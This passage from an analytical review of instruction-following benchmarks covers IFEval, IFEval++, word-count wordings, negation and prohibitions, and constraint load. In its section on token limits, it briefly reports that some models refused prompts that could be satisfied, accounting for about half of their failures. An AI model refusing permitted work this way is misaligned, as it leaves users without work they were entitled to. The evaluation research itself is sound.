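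The checker must also accept responses that satisfy each wording. One IFEval prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker accepted only responses with fewer than six. Dong and colleagues corrected this and similar faults before building their own test on IFEval's prompts.

### Repeated sampling as the baseline

Random sampling accounts for 10–34% of the variance in models' outputs on creative tasks, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). A researcher who collects one response per wording may mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

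*Brittlebench* (2026) separates the sources of variation with a standard formula:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(E[Y | D, P] | D)] + E[Var(Y | D, P)]

Here Y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, D is the test item, and P is the version of the prompt. The first term measures how much items differ in difficulty, the second how much results vary with the prompt version, and the third how much they vary when a model answers the same prompt again. Researchers who run each prompt only once can't separate the last two terms. *Brittlebench* reports only two components, and describes the prompt component as an upper bound on the effect of changing the prompt.

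*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated prompts with reworded ones under identical sampling. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two responses differed in correctness more often when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's responses differed in correctness in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings, so more than a third of the apparent sensitivity to wording would have appeared without any rewording.

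The paper also compared five attempts using different wordings with five attempts using a single wording. Varying the wording made it more likely that at least one answer would be correct, but less likely that all five would be. Repeating one prompt therefore makes a model look more reliable than it is for users who phrase things differently. But the test mostly used questions with right answers, so the result concerns correctness more than compliance with constraints.

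### Whether scoring exaggerates the effect

Sclar and colleagues (2024) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reported that small changes to a prompt could alter benchmark scores considerably. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each.

One common scoring method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, Google's Gemma 2 9B got between 25% and 90% of the ARC-Challenge science questions right, depending on the template, and the standard deviation was 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a model judge scored them, the standard deviation was only half a point. (The paper says that these second scores spanned a range of 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible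 with twelve scores and so small a standard deviation. The figure was probably meant to be 0.017.)

For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a checking program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its scores varied about as little as the judge's.

The evidence about average accuracy is convincing, but individual answers changed more than the averages did. Human annotators examined Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions. On 14% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, but its overall accuracy hardly moved, so the changes must have largely cancelled out. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions had mixed results. The study did not repeat each template with random sampling, so it is unclear how many of these changes were due to wording.

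The argument also applies only partly to instruction following. A judge that checks for the right answer will accept it in the wrong format, which is reasonable if the format is incidental. But if the user requires eight words or valid JSON, the test is meant to measure whether the model follows the format.

### Ten versions of each IFEval prompt

In December 2025, Dong and colleagues released IFEval++, which expands each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a set of ten. The set contains the original and nine related prompts written by a language model, three for each of these kinds of change:

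- Rephrasing. "Write a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep" becomes a request for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies for sleeping well. Both versions ask for at least 400 words.
- Adding a distractor. The prompt gains a second requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the checker ignores.
- Reconfiguring the constraint or task. "At least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", for example, and the checker changes to match.

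Another language model screened the prompts for errors. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 2,997.

The main measure, reliable@k, counts a case as a success only if the model passes all k prompts in the set. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and all of them scored lower on this measure than on the original prompts. GPT-5 fell the least, from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The small Qwen3-0.6B fell by 61.8%. Some models also changed rank. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on the full sets.

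GPT-5's fall to 78.4% does not in itself show sensitivity to wording, because independent failures alone would have lowered its rate to about 66%. If it always failed on the same few prompts, its rate over ten repeats would still be 95.9%. The true rate for ten repeats must lie between these two figures, as 78.4% does. Dong and colleagues measured this rate in four other models, and the table compares it with the rate that independent failures would give.

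| Model | One prompt | Ten prompts, if failures were independent | Ten repeats of one prompt | Ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

All four models did 12 to 18 points worse on related prompts than on repeats, so the changes to the prompts had an effect beyond chance. The real gap may be larger, because the repeats used random sampling, while for the related prompts the models always chose the most likely next token.

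But two of the three kinds of change, distractors and reconfigured prompts, alter what the prompt asks for, and they seem to account for much of the loss. Llama 3.3 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of cases. Its baseline for ten repeats of the same prompt is 85.6%, and it would pass four repeats at least that often, so the rephrasings may not have lowered its rate. Its rate was 80.0% with distractors and 80.6% with reconfigured prompts, both below that baseline. GPT-5's rates fall in the same order, with 90.4% for rephrasings, 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for distractors, but it has no measured baseline.

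Compliance also falls more for harder instructions. For six leading models, average compliance with instructions to write entirely in capitals fell from 79.7% on single prompts to 38.7% on full sets. For instructions to include a title, it fell only from 99.1% to 96.0%. A model that often fails an instruction is more likely to fail at least one of the ten prompts in a set.

Dong and colleagues also tried to improve reliability by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. Training on general instructions slightly lowered its score on the full sets, while training on further variations of IFEval's prompts raised it from 34.8% to above 45%. The researchers removed only training prompts that exactly matched a test prompt, so the model was still trained on the same tasks and constraints as in the test. The gain may come from this overlap rather than from less sensitivity to wording.

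Repeated sampling helped more. The researchers generated several responses to each prompt and assumed that a program could select one that passed, so the method works only where a user has such a program. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored higher than Llama 3.3 did with one, and the gains levelled off at around twelve responses. The small models could therefore produce a suitable response to most of the related prompts, but not reliably.

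### One word count in many wordings

IFEval++ included only three rephrasings per prompt, and the published example barely changes the phrase "at least 400 words". *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the instruction itself much more. Its October 2026 test, WISE, consists of 100 short factual tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The researchers gave each task to 13 models from seven providers under several wordings of the length requirement and collected three responses each time. For each model, the task, required length, settings and checker stayed the same across wordings.

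The main results leave out two Gemini models. Their saved responses were only a few words long whatever length the instruction required, possibly because of a fault in collecting the output. The table gives average compliance for the other 11 models, where N is the required number.

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
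| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% |
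| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

Zhan and colleagues collected these results in two runs and included the positive wording in both. It scored 49.5% in the first run and 49.2% in the second, so chance can't explain losses of 10 to 30 points.

The "not" in these instructions leaves the required output unchanged, unlike the "not" in "do not use bullet points". Negation does not always cause a large drop in compliance, since the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the positive wording. A large drop can also occur without negation, as the researchers found when they tested two longer instructions on nine of the models. Compliance was 54.9% for the original positive wording, 48.2% for "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", and 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", where the number comes last. Compliance with "Avoid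 using any number of words other than N" was only slightly lower in the same run, at 33.8%.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the losses to a combination of length, the position of the number, sentence structure and negation. But their results also show that models scored about 47% or more on all four wordings that contain the phrase "exactly N words", and 41% or less on the other eight. We would expect this if models have learned to respond to that phrase, which would also help explain why the rephrasings in IFEval++ lowered scores so little. However, the wordings were not designed to test this idea, and the phrase may just be the clearest way to state the requirement. Researchers could test the idea by placing "exactly N words" late in a long, awkward sentence.

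The effect of wording also varied greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 83.0% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", slightly more often than with the positive wording, but only 35.7% of the time when the number came last. Putting the number last had almost no effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their compliance fell by about 15 points with "avoid". Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 49.3% with the positive wording to 5.0% with "avoid". These differences are evidence against a simple general mechanism in which any wording the model understands has the same effect.

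### Whether the wordings mean the same

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the losses could be due to instructions that were unclear or seemed optional. "Avoid", for example, often introduces a preference, as in "avoid long sentences". They asked five people whether each of six wordings required exactly N words, for each of the four lengths. At least 90% of the judgements for every wording were "yes". All 20 were "yes" for both the positive wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but models complied with the second 12.2 points less often.

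This comparison is good evidence that compliance depends on more than the requirement a human reader would recognise. But the check left out several wordings, including "do not use more or fewer than N words" and the two longer positive instructions. Readers may also find it easier to confirm a suggested meaning than to work one out themselves.

The researchers also didn't ask the models what the instructions meant. If a model can say that "use no word count except five" requires five words but then writes one word, it understands the requirement and fails to apply it. If it can't say so, it didn't understand the instruction, and its failure doesn't count against a general mechanism.

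### What the wrong answers look like

Some of the published errors look like ordinary answers to the question. Told to avoid any number of words other than five, GPT-4o mini answered "The capital of France is Paris", which has six. DeepSeek Chat answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" when the positive wording required five words, but just "Jupiter" when the wording was "Use no word count except 5". Across the 11 models, 9.3% of responses to that wording had at most two words, compared with 0.5% for the positive one. These errors fit the habit explanation, but Zhan and colleagues report no answers to the tasks without a length requirement, so we can't tell how many errors match the models' defaults.

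Errors in a second experiment point more clearly to the influence of familiar words. Each response had to contain a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time with a positive wording, 55.3% with a direct negation and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. In most of the additional failures, the models left the keyword out, often as if the instruction had banned it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash included, the share of responses without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under "avoid". Training on IFEval's constraint types gives models practice at leaving words out, and the "avoid" wording may have triggered this skill.

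Not every model made this error. GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only one point, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with "avoid" than with the positive wording. Claude Haiku handled the reworded keyword rule but not the reworded word count, so a model that copes with rewording on one constraint may not do so on another.

A third experiment, on JSON, had the opposite result. Average compliance was 13.1% with the positive wording, 16.1% with direct negation and 20.6% with "avoid". But GPT-4o mini accounts for all of the improvement under "avoid", rising from 7.0% to 55.0%, while DeepSeek Chat got worse. The checker was also very strict. It rejected JSON inside a code block, which models often produced and IFEval allows. Hua and colleagues' objection applies here, since a less rigid checker would accept many of these responses and might remove the difference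 between wordings.

### Effects on rankings

Zhan and colleagues found that a benchmark with a single template often can't rank models correctly, because an awkward wording lowers some models' scores more than others'. "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs compared with the positive wording. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. The other four wordings in that run reversed between 7.4% and 18.5% of pairs.

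Models with similar scores can change places by chance, so these figures need a resampling baseline too. Between the two runs of the positive wording, 5 of the 55 model pairs changed order, which gives a baseline of 9.1%. The 7.4% for "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" is therefore no evidence of an effect on rankings, and the 12.7% for "Your answer should have no length other than N words" is weak evidence. The 24.1% is well above the baseline, and Claude Opus's fall from 80.7% to 24.0% under that wording is far too large to be noise.

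### Limits of the word-count results

Counting words is hard for language models, and the average model failed half the time even with the clearest wording. An awkward sentence may easily cause a model to fail at a task it can only just do. The results for a looser requirement support this. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models averaged 89.4% with the positive wording and 80.6% with "avoid", a loss of 8.8 points instead of about 20. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the models found the keyword rule easier than an exact word count and still lost 33 points on it.

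The required answers were also very short, at most 12 words. One extra word breaks such an instruction, and a model has little room to adjust the length as it writes. The results may not apply to a 400-word article or to requirements of tone and content.

Conditions may also have changed between runs. With the same positive wording, DeepSeek Chat complied 36.3% and 34.0% of the time in the first two runs, but 49.3% in the run that also tested longer positive instructions. The provider may have updated the model behind that name. Comparing wordings within one run is therefore safer than comparing them across runs.

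Finally, Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 only with reasoning turned off, so its losses of up to 31 points may overstate what a user would see with reasoning on. A model that reasons can restate "use no word count except five" as "I need exactly five words", draft an answer and count its words. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually improved scores on their related prompts, especially for GPT-5-mini, although it lowered them for Qwen3-32B.

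## Prohibitions and reversed requirements

Zhan and colleagues' negative wordings left the required response unchanged, but adding "not" to an instruction can also reverse the requirement. "Include the word *house*" and "do not include the word *house*" share nearly all their words but have opposite requirements, so the pair is a directional test, which checks whether the response changes in the expected way.

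Suppose a user asks for a short description of a street, and a model uses "house" in 40% of its descriptions when the prompt doesn't mention the word. The table shows how often three imaginary models might use the word with each instruction.

| Model | No instruction | "Include the word *house*" | "Do not include the word *house*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Reacts to the word "house" | 40% | 90% | 70% |
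| Follows the instruction | 40% | 98% | 2% |

The first model complies with the prohibition 60% of the time, although the prohibition has no effect on it. It would almost always comply with a ban on "xylophone", which it would rarely use anyway. The second model appears to follow instructions if a researcher tests only the positive instruction. A prompt that merely mentions a pub called the Old House would show that it doesn't, much like the letter-pair control for the invented languages.

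A model's habits make a prohibition harder to follow in two ways. Users mostly ban things that the model would otherwise produce, and banning a word puts it in the prompt, where a tendency to repeat earlier text could make the word more likely. The same tendency helps the model follow an instruction such as "include the word *house*".

### The pull towards a banned word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured this pull in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Rana, an independent researcher, published the study in January 2026 and later reran all the experiments to correct errors in the first version.

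The test has 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana kept a prompt only if another language model, which had not seen the intended answer, chose the same word. Qwen received each prompt in two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and the second also banned the obvious answer by name.

"Semantic pressure" is the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it:

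P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends | v)

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" doesn't. P₁ is the same probability with the ban in the prompt, and P₀ − P₁ measures how much the ban lowers that probability.

Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place.

| Pressure (P₀) | Prompts | Answers containing the banned word |
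|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

If the ban had no effect, the violation rate would roughly equal the pressure, and the last figure would be at least 80%. The ban therefore had a large effect, though it often failed. Rana fitted the curve 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76P₀)), which rises from about 5% at zero pressure to 45% at full pressure. The curve fits the averages well, but results vary widely among prompts with the same pressure.

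Many of these prompts have no correct answer once the obvious one is forbidden. A model that still answers "Paris" may be prioritizing accuracy over the ban, so the rates may overstate how often it would break a ban when a good alternative exists.

Rana also compared successes with failures. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's answer contained the banned word when the model always chose the most likely next token, which happened for 624 prompts. At a pressure of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. At a pressure below 0.2, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.02 in successes and *raised* it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures.

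Part of this gap follows from the definition, as Rana acknowledges, because the banned word can hardly be the model's answer unless P₁ is high. The increase at low pressure also mostly follows from the definition, though Rana argues that it does not. A word that starts with a probability below 0.2 must nearly always gain probability to become the most likely answer. The fact that such cases occur at all is more informative. They are uncommon, and over all 1,004 low-pressure prompts the ban raised the word's average probability by less than 0.01.

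Naming a word in a ban can therefore make the word more likely, but this is not the usual reason for failure. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word. Rana recommends bans that don't name the word, such as "do not mention any cities", but did not test them.

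### Which parts of the internal account are causal

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position in the text, every layer adds two contributions to a running internal state. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Rana used four methods to find where successes and failures diverge. The first three only observe the model, so their results are correlational.

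- Attention weights hardly differ. The model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.
- The logit lens converts the internal state after each layer into word probabilities. With this method, the banned word emerges only in layers 22 to 27. At high pressure it ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes, although the two groups were almost identical without the ban.
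- Attribution divides the word's final score among the model's components. At high pressure, the last feed-forward network pushed towards the banned word more strongly in failures (12.4 units against 9.7), and attention pushed against it less (0.8 against 1.2).
- Activation patching is causal, because it replaces part of the internal state with its value from the run without the ban and measures how the answer changes.

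Patching at the answer position had no effect in layers 0 to 17, since later layers could still get information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt. In later layers, patching raised the banned word's probability in cases where the model had obeyed the ban, by up to 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure is weak evidence because replacing the state after the final layer just restores the answer the model would have given without the ban. The smaller effects in the layers before it are better evidence that the ban acts late in the model.

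In failures, patching *lowered* the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had made the word more likely. But Rana sampled failures equally from each pressure level, although 70% of all failures were at high pressure, where the ban usually lowered the probability. Rana also didn't patch the feed-forward networks, so the evidence that they overpower the ban is still correlational.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give causal evidence of a similar conflict in six other open models. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer for at least 91.8% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction. Disabling attention in the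 later layers raised accuracy on negated sentences by 8 to 21 points. The researchers chose the best starting layer for each model on the same sentences, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. They conclude that the models process negation correctly, but that later shortcuts often override the result by promoting words associated with the negated one.

### Negated prompts and model size

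Early work suggested that larger models handled reversed requirements worse. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) reversed the instructions of nine tasks, for example by asking for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. They tested GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models, with up to 175 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the original prompts but worse on the reversed ones, and their average score across both stayed near 50%.

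A model that ignored the reversal would produce this result. If it answers a fraction p of the original prompts correctly, it answers 1 − p of the reversed ones correctly, so its average is always 50%. Models trained to follow instructions did only slightly better. Three 13-year-olds outscored the best method by an average of 31.3%. Fine-tuning on reversed prompts improved performance on those prompts but lowered it on the originals, so the average stayed near 50%.

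Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested four model families on two-option negated questions and found that accuracy did not always fall as models got larger. Depending on the family and the prompt, it fell, fell and then recovered, or rose throughout. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, accuracy rose with size in every family.

They explain this by separating knowledge of the answer from sensitivity to the negation. If a is accuracy on the original questions and u is the share of cases in which the model takes account of the negation, accuracy on the negated questions is roughly

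ua + (1 − u)(1 − a).

Raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 42% to 18% when u is 0.1, but raises it from 58% to 82% when u is 0.9. More knowledge helps only when u is above one half. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge (a) rose steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from originals rose suddenly at some point. The main experiment used only 100 questions, and some questions in the dataset are strange. One asks what a child does not want, with "marriage" marked right and "love" marked wrong.

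### What recent models do

Recent models still often miss a "not" in a question. In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues published *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, which used 105,048 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the original correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer to the negated version 48.0% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60.3% of the time, while six open models ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, much as the violations Rana reported rose with pressure.

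GPT-5.6 Luna didn't apply the negation in about half of its answers, although it could recognise the negation when asked to look for it. The model had also screened the questions, and the researchers kept only those whose negation it judged to have a single clear meaning. A model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip, since few people would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, but the screening makes that explanation less likely here.

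Explicit bans work better. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain related words. Google's small Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in only 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, but in 91.2% when the prompt listed and banned them. Naming the words may have made the model more likely to use them, but the ban more than offset any such effect.

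OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed Taboo's rules in 97.4% of descriptions with reasoning and 72.2% without. Taboo also leaves a player many ways to describe the target, unlike Rana's one-word questions. This may be one reason compliance was so much higher, although the models and languages differed too.

### A robot that learned to obey prohibitions

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme failure in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One prohibition was "pick up the drink that is not red", where the permitted drink was green. In simulation, a model called π0.5, trained only on ordinary instructions, succeeded on 92.77% of ordinary instructions and 2.60% of prohibitions. Choosing objects at random would have succeeded much more often, so the robot probably went for the object named in the prohibition, as it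 does in the failures the paper shows.

To correct this, the researchers froze the model and inserted new layers equal to 0.3% of its parameters. They paired each prohibition with an ordinary instruction that satisfied it ("pick up the drink that is green") and one that violated it. They then trained the new layers to make the model represent the prohibition and its accompanying image as it would if given the satisfying instruction instead. This training included no examples of a robot obeying a prohibition.

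| π0.5 | Ordinary instructions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| Simulation, with the new layers | 92.51% | 88.45% |
| Simulation, trained on demonstrations of prohibitions | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| Simulation, second model rewrites the instruction | 71.58% | 55.70% |
| Physical robot, before | 91.6% | 12.4% |
| Physical robot, with the new layers | 90.8% | 88.8% |

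The robot still handed over a knife in 21 of 25 trials when asked for one, so it had not simply learned to avoid whatever the prohibitions mentioned. The gains were smaller for two other models, which reached 57.75% and 63.30% on prohibitions.

### Repaired input or separate skills

The result suggests that the fault lay in how the model processed the instruction. The frozen parts could already move either drink, and training changed only the information that reached them. Rewriting prohibitions as positive instructions also raised success to 55.70% without training the robot further, even though the rewriting model made mistakes, such as turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate".

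But Li and colleagues aimed to adapt the robot to a given set of prohibitions, and they tested the same 13 that they had trained on in simulation. So the new layers might have learned what "not" does to any instruction, or just 13 separate translations, such as "not red" to "green". Both would produce the same scores. Replacing the green drink with a yellow one, or telling the robot to "leave the red drink alone", would help to distinguish these explanations.

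Yoon and colleagues found better evidence of transfer in a language model. They trained Gemma 3 12B to respond to negation on one set of factual questions, then tested it on five other sets, two of which used images. The share of changed answers on those five rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. This is evidence for a process shared across subjects rather than a separate skill for each, but all six sets used the same four expressions, such as "not" and "never".

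The same study shows how a large gain can come from a shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate on the five other sets to 86.5%, but the model relied heavily on a few stock answers. When the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions, fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. Some reversals in the robot tests would expose a fixed preference of this kind, since one instruction bans the water and another bans the soy sauce. However, the robot had trained on both.

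## New combinations of known constraints

The robot trained on every prohibition in its test, so it could have learned a separate response to each one. A novel combination of constraints, which each appeared in training but never together, excludes that possibility. The model can't have learned a response to the whole set, so it has to work one out from what it knows about the parts.

### Systematicity and SCAN

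The idea of testing new combinations comes from an older dispute about neural networks. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They attributed this to the two thoughts having the same parts, combined in the same way. They argued that a neural network could learn the first sentence without the second, so modeling the mind as a network did not explain why people who understand one always understand the other.

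In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network must translate simple commands into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". The networks almost always failed on commands like "jump twice", although they did nearly perfectly when the researchers divided the commands between training and test at random. A random division mostly tests combinations that resemble the trained ones, so the high score did not reveal this failure.

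Neural networks can overcome this failure with suitable training. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a network could handle such commands after training on many small artificial languages. Results for language models are mixed. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) cites work in which models that could answer the parts of a question still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, regardless of model size.

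### Load and novelty

Researchers use the word "compositional" for both the difficulty of meeting many constraints at once and that of meeting a combination of constraints that was absent from training. These difficulties can occur separately, because a model may have been trained on a particular set of ten constraints but never on a given pair.

Most tests of combined constraints vary the number of constraints, including two early ones from 2024, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Instructions Multiply* that FollowBench had only 17 prompts for each number of mixed constraints, and that ComplexBench changed the task along with the number of constraints. For their own test, they added one to ten compatible instructions to each of 216 tasks from IFEval. In every model tested, compliance fell with every, or nearly every, added instruction.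 The fall looked much smaller when a model judged the responses. With five instructions, checkers accepted 57.4% of responses and a GPT-4o judge accepted 81.5%.

Harada and colleagues also predicted success on "unseen instruction combinations" to within about ten points, using little more than the number of instructions. "Unseen" here means that the combinations were left out of the data used to fit the statistical formula that made the predictions. The language models may or may not have trained on them, so the result is not evidence of how models handle new combinations.

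Some tests change the number of constraints and other features at the same time. In *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the easiest prompts have one or two constraints of a single type, and the hardest have four to eight constraints of four types. Average accuracy fell from 80.82% to 36.76%, which could be due to the number of constraints or to their variety.

Outsiders can verify that a combination of constraints is new to a model only if they know what the model was trained on. They usually don't know this for commercial models, so the evidence on leading models is almost entirely about how well they handle many constraints at once.

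### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

The most detailed study of load is Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva published in August 2026. It uses 36 types of program-checked constraint, including an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter, a table of a given size, a set of integers with a given sum, and sentences that each begin with the last word of the previous one. Each prompt gives a topic and 1 to 12 constraints. Each of 15 models answered about 4,500 prompts.

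The models met a single constraint in an average of 70.7% of responses. With eight constraints, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses.

The table gives the per-constraint rates with one and eight constraints. The fourth column shows how often each model would meet all eight if its failures were independent, which is its per-constraint rate raised to the eighth power. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which the model met all of them less than 50% of the time.

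| Model | One constraint | Eight constraints, each | Eight constraints, all, if independent | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 17.1% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | under 0.1% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | under 0.1% | 3 |
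| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | under 0.1% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.3% | 45.9% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 56.8% | 44.0% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 42.7% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 0.1% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | under 0.1% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | under 0.1% | 1 |
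| Average | 70.7% | 40.7% | 1.5% | |

The abstract's limit of five or six constraints for reliable instruction following applies only to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

Vasileva found that longer prompts did not contain harder constraints, judging by how often models met each constraint when it was the only one. The study also sorted the prompts into easy, medium and hard thirds. The easy third began at 94% and the hard third at 44%, but both fell to about 1.5% with nine to twelve constraints. The order of the constraints, which a program shuffled for each prompt, made almost no difference.

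These controls measure how hard each constraint is alone, but not how hard the constraints are together. For example, leaving out a letter is harder for a writer who also can't repeat a word. A program discarded provably impossible sets, including about 82% of random sets of eight constraints, but some of the remaining sets may be close to impossible for anyone. In the notation used earlier, d(x, c) rises with load by an unknown amount.

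Some failures had little to do with the constraints. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per response, including any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit was 16,384. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate first fell below half at three constraints with the standard limit and at five with a larger one. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on prompts that could be satisfied were refusals.

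### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing had no consistent effect. With a plan, GPT-5.5's all-constraints rate fell below half at one fewer constraint than without it. Asking a model to check and revise its answer raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Claude Opus 4.7.

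Taking five attempts and keeping any that passed helped more. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, but they would have been 51 to 54 points if the attempts had been independent. The five answers to a prompt nearly always differed, so the models were failing the same prompts with different answers. The chance of success therefore depends in large part on the prompt, as it did when Dong and colleagues repeated single IFEval prompts.

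One case in the appendix shows that a model can understand a requirement and still fail to meet it. The task was to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted words and corrected errors, but failed the check because two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guaranteed equal counts. Pass rates in such a test therefore depend partly on whether a model finds a shortcut.

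### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the rate of satisfying all constraints is roughly the product of the per-constraint rates. The overall averages don't fit this. Multiplying the average per-constraint rate of 40.7% across eight constraints gives about 0.08%, but the observed rate was 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

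Part of the gap comes from averaging over models with different rates. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, as the table shows. GPT-5.5 accounts for about three quarters of that figure.

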